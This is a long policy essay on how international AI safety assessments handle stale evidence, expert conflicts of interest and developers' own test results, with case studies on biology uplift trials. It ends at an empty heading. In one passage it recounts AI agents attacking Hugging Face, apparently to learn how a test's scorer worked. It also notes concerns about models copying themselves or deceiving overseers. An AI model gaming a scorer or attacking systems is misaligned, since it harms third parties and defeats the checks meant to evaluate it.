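The 2026 Safety Report states that AI agents can "reliably" complete some coding tasks that would take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. This pace shows how much a delay of a few months can matter. The report came out on 3 February 2026 (PR Newswire, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, 2026) and drew on evidence published before December 2025.

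"Reliably" probably means 80% of the time, but METR's better-known measure is the length of task that a model completes 50% of the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, put Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes on that measure, or a little over five hours. Anthropic had released that model in November 2025, just before the Safety Report's cut-off. It released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the month the report appeared, and METR later put that model at about 12 hours.

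The 50% time horizon had therefore more than doubled between the report's evidence cutoff and the month of publication. If the 80% time horizon grew in proportion, the report's figure of half an hour should already have been a little over an hour when it was published. This is only a rough correction, because METR's estimates have wide margins of error. At the UN panel's doubling time of 4.6 months, the figure would reach about four hours by February 2027, when a reader might still be using the 2026 edition.

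The UN panel also relied on old evidence. Its July 2026 report includes a chart of METR's time horizons whose highest label is four hours, a third of METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. The chart comes from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which used data up to December 2025. The panel handled old evidence better elsewhere in the report. It cited tests in which AI agents beat human researchers on tasks of up to two hours, and warned that the results were "a floor, not a ceiling" because models had improved since.

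Anyone who quotes such a finding should give the dates of both the evidence and the report. A regulation should include the number only if someone has the job of updating it.

Short updates can fill some of the gap. Writing on the first Safety Report ended in early December 2024, and two weeks later OpenAI announced much better test results for a new model, o3. Bengio added a note about o3 before the report came out in January 2025. Later that year, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl argued in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that no single annual report could keep up with the field, and they announced the first "Key Update", a shorter publication on recent developments.

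The UN panel has tried this too. In September 2026 it published a report on AI agents and the loss of human control that focused particularly on the attack on Hugging Face, according to the Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*. The report came out about two months after the attack and less than four weeks after OpenAI and the outside team had published their investigations, while governments were still deciding how to respond.

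The panel produces its briefs faster than its annual reports, but Oweke points out that the briefs go through less scientific scrutiny. That matters for disputed questions, such as why the agents attacked Hugging Face. Bengio described the incident as a case of a misaligned goal, while the outside investigators thought the agents were mostly trying to learn how the test's scorer worked. These explanations are compatible, but a government might respond differently depending on which one it emphasised.

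A sensible division would be for short updates to report new facts, such as a test result or an incident, and for the annual report to make broad judgements about causes and remedies. Each update should state which findings in the last full report it replaces. Otherwise, officials may keep quoting old figures because they appear in the longer, more authoritative document.

### Scientists from rival countries

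Some academic networks try to agree on what governments or researchers should do next, instead of summarising what is already known. They can also bring together scientists from countries whose governments barely cooperate on AI.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety began in Britain in October 2023. Bengio and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, convened them with two Chinese computer scientists, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University. Participants have usually met for a few days and then signed a short public statement.

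| Meeting | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, UK, October 2023 | Leading developers should spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety |
| Beijing, March 2024 | No AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power improperly, help to build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks or deceive its overseers about these abilities |
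| Venice, September 2024 | Countries should prepare jointly for AI emergencies, require developers to show that their models are safe and fund research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Developers should provide safety assurances, and countries should agree on limits that others can verify |

The Beijing statement has the clearest parallel in an official text. Two months later, at the AI summit in Seoul, 27 countries and the EU signed a ministerial statement that listed models copying themselves without explicit human approval among the possible severe risks. The scientists may have influenced this wording, but officials could also have taken the idea from testing organisations, which had been studying self-copying since at least 2023. The ministers recognised the risk but did not prohibit anything. Chinese scientists had helped to write the Beijing statement, yet China attended the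 summit and did not sign the ministerial one, so agreement between scientists is poor evidence of what their governments will accept.

The Singapore Consensus, published in May 2025, has the more modest aim of identifying research priorities. Singapore's government brought together more than 100 people from 11 countries, including academics from the United States and China, staff of several safety institutes and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Building on the first Safety Report, they agreed on priorities in three areas: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems after release.

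The participants looked for problems on which competitors could work together without giving away an advantage. Rival companies or countries both benefit from a better way to detect when a model is deceiving its testers, but they have much less reason to share a technique that also makes models more capable. Adan and colleagues made a similar distinction for safety institutes.

The Singapore Consensus does not commit anyone to fund or carry out the research it lists. A list like this is more likely to influence grants and joint projects than treaties, and its effect is hard to trace because many of the topics were already popular. A research funder could show its influence by stating which priorities each new grant addresses.

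The organisers of both networks invited the participants. Researchers who already worry about severe risks are probably more likely to be invited and to accept, while those who think these risks distract from present harms may stay away. "Consensus" in the title of a document from either network means agreement among the participants. An international body should ask a few well-qualified sceptics to respond in writing before it relies on such a document.

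The networks also overlap a good deal with the two assessments. Bengio, who has roles in both assessments and the Dialogues, also helped to organise the Singapore meeting. Russell, Yao and Zhang are senior advisers to the Safety Report, and two of its other senior advisers, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, sit on the UN panel. Some overlap is hard to avoid because expertise in this field is scarce, but it means similar conclusions from these groups are not fully independent.

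The reports also cite each other. For example, the UN panel cites the 2026 Safety Report for its remark about developers' goodwill. An official who finds this claim in both documents has found only one assessment, and would need to read the underlying studies to judge the strength of the evidence.

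## Handling experts' conflicts of interest

Some scientists who write these assessments work for AI companies, own shares in them or rely on them for research money. Such a tie is a conflict of interest if it could bias an expert's judgement on the subject being assessed. The expert may still be right and may feel no pressure, but readers cannot tell whether the tie affected a particular sentence. The InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest*, written for a network of science academies, warns that allegations of conflict can undermine a report even when its authors are fully competent.

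### How academics come to depend on companies

A company grant pays for students and equipment, and a professor who hopes to renew it has a reason not to annoy the donor. Some company money arrives through an intermediary such as the AI Safety Fund, which reduces this conflict but doesn't remove it. Other academics also work for companies. Silvio Savarese, a member of the UN panel, is both chief scientist at Salesforce and a professor at Stanford, according to the United Nations' *Panel Members*. Former employees may still own shares, and researchers who want a job in industry may be reluctant to criticise a likely employer.

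Computing power and access to models also tie researchers to companies, though less visibly. Suppose a university team needs 500 advanced chips for a month to repeat an experiment, and a cloud company lends them for free. The team may not think of this as funding, but the company can refuse next time. A team that studies the inner workings of closed models similarly depends on their developers for access.

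Companies built nearly all of the notable AI models of 2025, and Epoch AI estimated that year that companies owned about 80% of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it tracked, up from 40% in 2019. The figures on researchers are older. *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) reported that about 70% of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. For *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla examined the CVs of AI professors at four North American universities. Of the 83 professors whose funding they could determine, 48 had received money from a large technology company.

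Both figures on people's ties predate ChatGPT, and nobody seems to have published a comparable count for professors since. Oweke describes AI research as heavily funded by industry but gives no percentage. A body that wants a current figure for its own experts will have to ask them.

In their short biographies, six of the UN panel's 40 members list a job at a company that develops or sells AI (Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce, Sberbank and Multiverse Computing). At least four others run or helped to found smaller firms. The biographies do not cover grants, shares or free computing power, so the true number of members with company ties is probably higher.

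### Three disclosure systems

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses medicines for the EU, makes the most information public. Every year, its experts declare their jobs, consultancies and research for drug companies, and any shares they hold in those companies. The agency publishes the declarations in a database that anyone can search by expert name.

Staff at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) compare each expert's declaration of interests with the work the expert would do. Committee members face stricter limits than occasional advisers. Most past ties stop counting after about three years, but someone who led the development of a medicine generally may not assess it at all. An expert with a conflict can sometimes answer questions as a witness and then leave before the others reach a conclusion. The minutes record such restrictions.

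Even this system has failed. In March 2024, the EU's Court of Justice annulled a refusal to approve a medicine, partly because an expert the agency had consulted was also working on a rival product. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a human rights group, expects AI companies to use the same argument. It warns in *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* that they could get EU decisions overturned if the experts advising the AI Office are not objectively impartial.

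The World Health Organization (WHO) asks experts to fill in a form before each meeting, declaring their interests over roughly the previous four years. Its staff then decide whether each expert can take part fully, must miss part of the discussion or cannot attend. For many groups, the WHO also publishes the proposed members' names and short biographies in advance so that the public can comment. The other participants are told about relevant interests at the start of the meeting, and the final report lists them. The report gives less detail than the EMA provides, but readers can see the interests in the same document as the advice.

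Secrecy about experts' industry ties made it harder for the WHO to defend its response to the 2009 flu pandemic. In 2010 the medical journal *BMJ* reported that experts who had helped write the WHO's pandemic guidance had also done paid work for drug companies, and that the WHO had not published these ties. An outside review later found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced the WHO's decisions. By then the accusation had circulated for about a year, and the WHO had no published declarations to cite in response.

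The IPCC keeps experts' conflict-of-interest forms confidential. Its policy, last amended in 2024, requires lead authors, review editors and senior officials to declare significant and relevant interests before they start work, and to report changes every year (IPCC, 2024). The form covers pay, investments, patents, travel funding and research support. Research support includes equipment and facilities, so free computing power would probably count.

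A scientific bureau reviews each author's form. Difficult cases go to a committee made up of the IPCC's elected leaders and two legal experts from UN agencies. Committee members may not judge their own cases. An expert can resolve a conflict by selling the shares or stepping back from the relevant discussion. If neither works, the expert normally cannot take part. The committee can make an exception for someone who offers a "unique contribution", but it must then publish the conflict and its reasons for the exception.

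The IPCC counts only current interests, which include a pending job application but not the possibility of applying one day. A professor who left an AI company two years ago and sold all her shares would therefore have nothing to declare to the IPCC. She would have to declare these past interests to the WHO, and she might still face restrictions under the EMA's rules.

Confidential forms may encourage fuller answers, especially about family or money. But outsiders have to trust that the IPCC's leaders were strict with their own colleagues. It is easier to trust an organisation with more than 30 years of published reports than a panel in its first year.

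### Why disclosure is not enough

Disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice worse. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) describes an experiment in which people guessed the value of a jar of coins after seeing it briefly from a distance. Advisers who had examined the jar more closely suggested a figure. Advisers who were paid more when the guess was accurate suggested about $16 on average, and those who were paid more when the guess was high suggested about $20. When advisers with the second incentive had to disclose it, the average suggestion rose to about $24. The guessers allowed for the bias, but not enough, and guessed less accurately than they did without the disclosure.

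Advisers may have felt freer to exaggerate once they had given a warning. Scientists would probably behave better than those advisers because they have reputations to protect. But readers of a scientific report have a harder task than the people who guessed the value of the coins. If one of 40 authors works for a developer, readers do not know which sentences that author wrote or changed, so they cannot tell which to discount.

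Recusal keeps an expert out of discussion, drafting and decisions on the matter that creates the conflict, but lets them work on the rest of the report. For example, the UN panel's first thematic brief assessed how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. Google and Meta compete with OpenAI, and Microsoft owns a large stake in it. Panel members employed by those three companies had good reason to recuse themselves from that brief, and the panel could add a one-line note saying whether they did.

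The IPCC distinguishes a conflict of interest, where someone could gain directly and materially from a report, from a bias, which is a firmly held view. It manages bias by choosing authors who disagree with one another. In September 2026, a reporter asked panel member Joëlle Barral, an executive at Google DeepMind, about warnings that AI could kill everyone, and she said that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Her remark suits her employer, but it is poor evidence of bias because Maria Ressa, the panel's co-chair, also criticised the extreme way people discuss AI risk, according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. Barral's job is still a conflict when the panel assesses Google's models.

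The same test applies to people who worry most about AI. Yoshua Bengio's concern about losing control of AI is an opinion, which members with other views can balance. He is also co-president of LawZero, a non-profit that researches safer AI and could raise money more easily if governments share his concern. He should declare that role, as a company employee declares a salary.

### The UN panel

Governments agreed that members of the UN panel should disclose conflicts of interest, but left the panel to decide how to handle them. A June 2025 draft (United Nations, 2025) only encouraged candidates to disclose conflicts, though it covered "actual, potential and perceived" ones. The next draft made disclosure compulsory and dropped those words. The UN General Assembly's final resolution requires full disclosure from candidates as part of their nomination and from members throughout their term,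 but it does not require anyone to publish the declarations.

The United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel, written before the preliminary report came out, says that disclosure helps keep the advice impartial, but does not mention publishing the disclosures or recusal. The report adds that members have promised not to accept instructions from any government or other source. That promise helps protect against government pressure, but an employee worried about her job may favour her employer without being told to.

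Funding is another weak point. The resolution invites contributions from companies as well as governments and foundations, as long as they are made public, so an AI developer could help pay for an assessment of its own industry. When Guterres announced his list of candidates, a journalist asked how the UN could support the panel when it was running out of money. He replied that he had no doubt about finding funds, according to the UN transcript.

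The preliminary report thanks Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic fund built on technology wealth, for "financial and in-kind contributions". Tucker and colleagues at Umeå University found no statement of the amounts, any conditions, or the split between money and other help, and no declarations of individual members' interests. The amounts matter because a donor that pays for a few plane tickets has much less influence than one that covers half the budget.

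Tucker and colleagues wrote that the missing information "is not evidence of capture". They made five proposals:

1. Publish a method for weighing evidence, choosing priorities and reaching conclusions, including how much agreement counts as consensus.
2. Publish meeting summaries, records of deliberation, the evidence received and the replies to expert feedback.
3. Show where members disagree and how strong the evidence is for each position.
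4. Publish every member's interests and the amount and conditions of every donation, and set up a standing committee with rules on recusal.
5. Pool the donations so that no government's money is linked to a particular report, and separate the scientific work from the secretariat.

The fourth proposal would help most, because it combines disclosure with oversight by someone who can act on what is disclosed. Under the second, members may speak less freely if they expect the minutes to record their doubts. Publishing the reasons for each decision without naming speakers would avoid much of that problem.

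The fifth proposal concerns the UN's own interests. The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates the secretariat, and its staff also raise the panel's money. According to Oweke, governments had been unwilling to give that office the secretariat role because UN agencies compete for mandates and donations. The UN states that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that no UN office approves the findings. These rules are sensible, but the people who organise the panel's work still have to satisfy its donors.

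Tucker and colleagues declared that Virginia Dignum, one of the five, sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and that their laboratory receives EU grants. *Tech Policy Press*, which published the article, disclosed that it had received money from the Omidyar Network. Readers can take these ties into account in a minute or two, but they cannot do so for the panel's 40 members.

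The panel does not appear to have answered the five proposals or published a conflict-of-interest policy. In September 2026, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts". A grant from someone who once financed a developer is usually a weaker tie than a developer's salary. The tie is stronger if the donor still owns shares in the developer, so a declaration should include such details.

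### Ten candidates and three rules

The strongest objection to strict conflict-of-interest rules is that they exclude the people who know most. The European Commission accepted this drawback in its draft rules for the scientific panel that advises the AI Office. ICCL's *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* quotes the draft as barring experts with "financial or other interests" in an AI provider. The final regulation (European Union, 2025) also requires experts to declare relevant circumstances of close family members.

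An invented example shows what each approach costs. A scientific panel has ten candidates, and two frontier developers, Alder and Birch, dominate the market.

| Candidate | Expertise | Tie |
|---|---|---|
| A | Training frontier models | Employee of Alder, with shares |
| B | Training frontier models | Professor with a half-time job at Birch |
| C | Testing for dangerous abilities | Professor whose computing power comes from Alder |
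| D | Testing for dangerous abilities | Works for a non-profit that gets early access to both companies' models |
| E | Safeguards | Left Birch two years ago and sold all shares |
| F | Jobs and wages | None |
| G | Human rights | None, but has campaigned to halt frontier AI |
| H | African languages | None |
| I | AI in public services | Chairs a government's AI strategy committee |
| J | Training large models | Employee of a state-owned bank that sells AI |

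**Exclusion** removes everyone with a current tie to a company or government, leaving E, F, G and H. The panel loses everyone who currently trains large models or tests them for dangerous abilities. E's inside knowledge is two years old, and a rule that also covered ties from the past four years would remove E too. The remaining members have no money at stake, but they would have to take many of the developers' technical claims on trust. G's opinion would also carry more weight in a panel of four than in one of ten.

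**Balance** means admitting people with ties but limiting their number. Suppose the invented panel has six seats, with at most two for people with company ties and one for someone with a government tie. Its members might be B, D, F, G, H and I. They cover six subjects, and four of them have no company ties. But only B and D can check a technical claim about Birch's models, and both depend on Birch. The other four could outvote them without knowing whether B and D were right.

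**Recusal by topic** lets all ten experts join the panel. Everyone can probably help with a chapter on how to test models in African languages, because it threatens nobody's income. A, C and D would withdraw from an assessment of Alder's newest model because they depend on Alder, and B and J would withdraw because they work for competitors, leaving E, F, G, H and I. If the panel assesses whether voluntary testing works, expert I should probably withdraw too, because that expert's government may have chosen it. That leaves only E, F, G and H, the same four who would remain under exclusion.

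Recusal works best for questions about one company or product. International bodies most often ask about the whole industry, and recusal works badly there because everyone with a company tie has a similar interest.

Excluding A from the panel would lose some expertise on these questions, but the panel can still hear from A without letting A write the conclusion. A could explain how Alder tests its models, answer written questions and correct factual errors in a draft, as the EMA's expert witnesses do. A's contract with Alder probably forbids A to reveal the most useful secrets, so a seat on the panel would add less inside knowledge than the objection about lost expertise assumes. The International AI Safety Report was produced without any writer who listed a frontier developer as an employer, though companies commented on its drafts.

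A sensible panel would combine the rules: admit people with modest ties, bar current employees and shareholders of frontier developers from drafting conclusions about the industry, and publish each recusal. It would also need money to hire a tester with no ties to Alder or Birch, because otherwise F, G and H would depend on E for nearly every technical judgement.

### Ties to governments

A government post can also create a conflict of interest, because governments own AI companies, compete for investment and defend their own policies. The IPCC's form covers paid and unpaid roles in government agencies. In its policy, the IPCC also advises authors not to be in a position to approve, on a government's behalf, text they helped write.

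Yutaka Matsuo, a UN panel member, chairs an expert committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office, and Japan helps to fund the panel. These ties do not show that he is biased, and they are irrelevant to most of the panel's report. But he should recuse himself from any passage that assesses Japan's AI policy, just as a Google employee should from any passage on Google's safeguards.

Andrei Neznamov, the Russian member, has both corporate and government ties. According to the United Nations, Ukraine's representative told the General Assembly that the Russian nominee's links included "managing a leading State-owned bank", and called this a potential conflict of interest. The panel's list gives him a narrower role at the bank, as Sberbank's managing director of human-centric AI, and says he chairs Russia's national AI ethics commission. He still has reason to recuse himself from assessments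 of Sberbank, its competitors and Russian policy, because Sberbank develops AI models and the Russian state controls it. An itemised public declaration of his interests would have let governments debate his actual job before they voted.

Staff of safety institutes need the same scrutiny. A British tester has no obvious financial interest in whether an American model is dangerous, and may be the independent expert a panel lacks. But because the tester's employer, the British government, has chosen voluntary agreements with developers, the tester should not write the panel's judgement on whether such agreements work.

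## Weighing evidence from interested parties

Even if a panel keeps a developer's employees out of its drafting, it may still have to use the developer's test results, which are often the only evidence on unreleased models. If the panel accepts all such results, developers in effect choose its conclusions, so it needs a way to decide how much weight to give a result from an interested party.

### Five questions about a result

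1. **Who produced it?** Count the people who paid for the work, chose the test and supplied the model, as well as the named authors.
2. **Who chose to publish it?** An outside evaluator may have done the work while the developer kept a right to block the report.
3. **What would readers have seen if the result had gone the other way?** Researchers who register a study publicly before it starts cannot easily bury it. A company can bury an internal test without anyone noticing.
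4. **Has anyone repeated it?** A repeat is worth most when different people do it with different money and data. Ten articles about one test are still one test.
5. **Does it help or hurt the source?** People rarely invent results that damage them.

The third question usually matters most. Suppose, for example, that developers test 1,000 models, half of them safe and half dangerous. For each one, the developer calls it safe, admits it is dangerous or publishes nothing.

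| | Developer publishes "safe" | Developer admits danger | Developer publishes nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 safe models | 450 (90%) | 10 (2%) | 40 (8%) |
| 500 dangerous models | 250 (50%) | 200 (40%) | 50 (10%) |
| Chance that the model is safe | 450 of 700, or 64% | 10 of 210, or 5% | 40 of 90, or 44% |

Before reading any evidence, an official should think a model 50% likely to be safe. A developer's claim of safety raises that only to 64%, because the developer makes the claim for 90% of safe models but also for about half of dangerous ones. A pass from an independent tester raises it from 50% to 90%, because the tester also passes 90% of safe models but only 10% of dangerous ones. The two results differ only because the developer calls more of the dangerous models safe.

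An admission of danger is much stronger evidence. In this example it makes danger 95% likely, because developers call only 2% of safe models dangerous. This holds only if the admission is against the developer's interests, but a company may gain from calling its model alarmingly powerful, since this can impress investors or support rules that burden its rivals. If developers called 20% of safe models dangerous, an admission would make danger only 67% likely.

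A reader can weigh a claim by dividing the chance that the source would publish it if it were true by the chance that the source would publish it if it were false. To combine sources, the reader multiplies the starting odds by each source's ratio. The developer's claim of safety has a ratio of 90 to 50, or 1.8, and the independent test has a ratio of 9. Starting from even odds, the two together give odds of 16.2 to 1 that the claim is true, or a probability of 94%. This calculation is valid only if the two sources' errors are independent, so a tester who only reanalyses the developer's data adds much less evidence.

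The starting odds matter too. If only one in ten models of a certain kind is safe, the developer's claim raises confidence that a model is safe from 10% to just 17%.

Nobody knows how often developers call dangerous models safe, but an official can try a range of rates. If the rate were 30%, a model they called safe would have a 75% chance of being safe. At 70%, the chance would fall to 56%. Even at the lower rate, the developer's claim is much weaker evidence than the independent test. Contracts, public registration and the company's past behaviour can help narrow the range.

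### Does AI help novices do dangerous biology?

Biosecurity researchers use "uplift" to mean the extra ability that AI gives someone compared with other resources, such as the internet. The evidence on uplift for novices looks contradictory.

The most widely cited alarming result comes from the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of 322 illustrated questions about solving practical problems in virus research. The non-profit SecureBio created it with researchers from the Center for AI Safety, the MIT Media Lab and a Brazilian university. According to TIME's *New Lab Partner*, virologists with PhDs averaged 22.1% on questions in their own areas, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 37.6%. Newer models scored 55% to 61%, according to the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The AI Safety Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum manages and AI developers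 helped finance, funded the test.

The main reassuring result comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which reports a randomised trial run by the non-profit Active Site in the summer of 2025. Active Site gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks. Three core tasks used low-risk materials to stand in for the work of producing a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that block dangerous requests. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

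That difference is one person, so the trial cannot show that AI made people do worse. The 95% confidence interval ranges from a drop of about three-quarters in the success rate to a 2.6-fold increase. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

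The people with AI did better on four of the five tasks, including one core task that 69% of them completed, compared with 55% of the others. None of these differences was statistically significant in the full group. In an analysis added afterwards, the researchers combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence against a very large effect, but weak evidence against a modest one.

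Developers published their own findings in 2026. Anthropic reported that its Mythos and Opus models helped biologists with PhDs work much faster and write better experimental plans than colleagues who had only the internet. But according to the Hindustan Times, every plan contained errors that would have made it fail. In November, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a test of 100 routine laboratory tasks and presented it as a way to help scientists. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) ranks the developer's own model among the best on the VCT, but adds that the test measures knowledge, not the ability to carry out an attack.

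The five questions give the following results.

| Question | VCT | Laboratory trial | Developers' statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who produced it? | SecureBio and academics, with money partly from developers | Active Site, with money from the Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio and the Packard Foundation | The developers |
| Who chose to publish? | Probably the researchers | The researchers, after an advisory board agreed | The developers |
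| What if it had gone the other way? | Unclear | Public registration made the trial hard to bury | Readers might have seen nothing |
| Has anyone repeated it? | Yes, on many newer models | Only in part | Rarely, because outsiders lack the access |
| Does it help or hurt the source? | Mostly hurts the developers that helped to fund it | Mostly helps them | Both |

Two funders of the trial, the Forum and Sentinel Bio, each had a representative on the board that authorised publication. The Forum's was its executive director, Chris Meserole. Funders had no authority over the design, but staff of all six Forum companies helped with design and operations. The board could reasonably have withheld an alarming result because it might help an attacker, so an alarming result was less certain to be published than a reassuring one. Because the trial was registered, outsiders at least knew it existed and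 could ask what had happened to it.

Developers helped fund both the alarming test and the reassuring trial, so the funding does not seem to have favored one answer. But the two studies are linked. Active Site chose the trial's models partly by their VCT scores, and Jasper Götting, who led the work on the VCT, also sat on the trial's three-person adjudication committee. The committee decided which participants had attended enough to count in a secondary analysis, without knowing which group they were in.

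Attempts to repeat the trial have been small. Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, gave a different task to employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in this kind of laboratory. Hong and colleagues describe such earlier studies as either very short or pilots with ten people or fewer. Active Site planned a larger follow-up for later in 2026.

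### How all three can be right

The VCT measures whether a model can answer an expert's question. The trial tested whether a beginner with a model could get a physical result, and Anthropic tested whether a model could improve an expert's plan. A model could do well on the VCT and still not help a beginner, who may not know what to ask or notice a wrong answer.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang et al., 2026) tested the step in between by letting novices use AI on written problems. The novices did substantially better than people with only the internet. On the VCT they scored 28%, about half of what the newest models score alone. Differences between the models may explain some of that gap, but people probably also fail to draw out much of a model's knowledge.

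Bad advice also contributed to the trial's result. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed a task that began with a choice people could make entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, but their notebooks showed that only 29 had finally used a choice and a method that could have worked. Twelve people succeeded, so the success rate for the manual part could have been as high as 41%, instead of the 21% that the original count implied. Lack of manual skill was therefore a smaller obstacle than it had seemed.

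The reanalysis, by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, also found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the mistakes. SecureBio has an interest in this finding, because it suggests that the company's own test measures knowledge that matters. The notebooks are still good evidence, since participants wrote them before anyone had thought of this argument. But better advice on a computer does not show how many more beginners would succeed in a laboratory.

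None of these sources shows what a novice could do with a current model. The newest models in the trial, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, became available to participants partway through and are now more than a year old. OpenAI's November test includes the much newer GPT-6 Astra, but it measures how well AI agents interpret experimental data without a novice involved. VCT scores for new models are available quickly but have become less useful. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many biology test questions no longer distinguish between models, though the hardest ones still do.

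Users of a VCT score should also check which questions the developer tested. *Beam Model Technical Report* gives the full test as 279 questions, not 322, and covers only the 107 that need no images. Its result is not comparable with the scores in TIME.

A fair summary for a minister is that AI models knew more than most experts by 2025, that they did not dramatically improve novices' laboratory work that summer, and that the effect today is unknown but probably larger. A new trial would be the best way to find out. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab might be able to run one, but companies may supply up to £200 million of its £300 million in funding, according to the Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. The lab should therefore register its studies in advance and keep the right to publish.

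### The UN panel's use of developers' data

Tucker and colleagues criticise the UN panel for relying on the kind of developers' evidence it warns about, but the panel has a partial defence. Its report describes the institutions that could provide independent assessments as "embryonic", so the panel often had nothing better to cite. It can also cite a source and warn readers about it without contradicting itself.

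But the warning has to affect how the panel uses the evidence, and the report doesn't show that it did. Developers have a reason to overstate their models' safety. They often have a reason to overstate capability too, because high scores attract customers. The panel therefore cannot treat a high capability score as an admission against interest just because it also implies more risk. Public scores can also be too low, since companies hold stronger models that they have not released, so the direction of the error differs from one figure to the next.

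The panel could deal with most of this by labelling its main figures by source: a developer's own tests, tests by outsiders who needed the developer's cooperation, or tests that anyone can repeat. METR's estimates of how quickly AI agents are improving would mostly get the second label. Giving ranges would also help. In its executive summary, the panel states that the length of certain software tasks agents can complete doubles every four to seven months. Over a year, that means roughly a threefold to an eightfold increase, and readers would not see that spread from a single figure.

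Labels would not correct for subjects on which nobody has collected data. Tucker and colleagues also complain that the panel gives much more prominence to frontier AI and catastrophic risk than to the everyday harms and inequalities of existing systems. They point to the research interests of its best-known members. The supply of data may be another reason, because developers publish a lot about what their newest models can do but have little reason to study, for example, cases where an automated system wrongly refused someone a benefit. A panel that summarises existing research will tend to repeat that imbalance unless it asks for new work.

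### How much evidence to require before acting

Almost everyone agrees that governments should base AI policy on evidence, but they disagree about how much is enough. Those who want a high standard can point to the biology research. In April 2025, the VCT results seemed to show that AI models could now give anyone the help of an expert virologist. A government that had legislated on those results alone would have overestimated what beginners could do with the models of the time. The trial's result surprised most of the experts and forecasters who had tried to predict it, and some lowered their estimates of the risk. Mistaken rules also do harm, for example by making models refuse to answer legitimate scientific questions.

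One argument against requiring a high standard of evidence before regulating is that a developer can say nobody has proved its model dangerous while withholding the records that might prove it. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell point out that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. They want governments to begin with rules that produce evidence, such as duties to test models, keep records and let outsiders examine them. A lack of evidence is not a reasonable objection to these rules, because their purpose is to gather it.

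Good evidence also takes time. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to a post for METR (2026) by a researcher who worked on it. Developers usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and they released four frontier models while the trial was running. Some proof may never be available, because researchers who made components of a biological weapon to show that AI had helped them would probably violate the Biological Weapons Convention.

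How much certainty a government needs depends on the cost of being wrong. Suppose a safeguard costs €10 million and would prevent €100 million of harm if a model is dangerous. The safeguard is worth its cost if the chance of danger is above 10%. In the earlier example, a developer's claim of safety leaves a 36% chance of danger, so the government should require the safeguard even though the model is probably safe. An independent test alone lowers the chance to 10%, the break-even point, and the claim and test together lower it to about 6%. This rule gives a developer that wants to avoid the expense a reason to invite independent testers, whereas waiting for proof of danger would give it a reason to keep them out.

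Expensive or permanent restrictions need stronger evidence. A ban on publishing some kinds of biological research, for example, could do lasting damage if the fear behind it proved wrong.

Governments can also decide which result would lead to which action before anyone knows whom the result will suit. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, forecasters estimated that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a repeat of the wet-lab trial found a fivefold uplift from LLMs. With that estimate as a starting point, a government could commit to requiring stronger safeguards at that level of uplift, or a lower one, and developers could prepare them before the results arrive.

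The METR post proposes a trial about every six months, with quicker tests for each model in between. It acknowledges that this works only if a developer can still tighten the safeguards after release. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot do that, so the evidence on open-weight models has to come before release.

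## Turning company practice into commitments and standards

The idea of deciding in advance which test result will trigger which safeguard comes from AI companies' safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023. An international pledge and two American state laws have since adopted the idea, but it lost its most demanding part along the way.

### Anthropic's first policy

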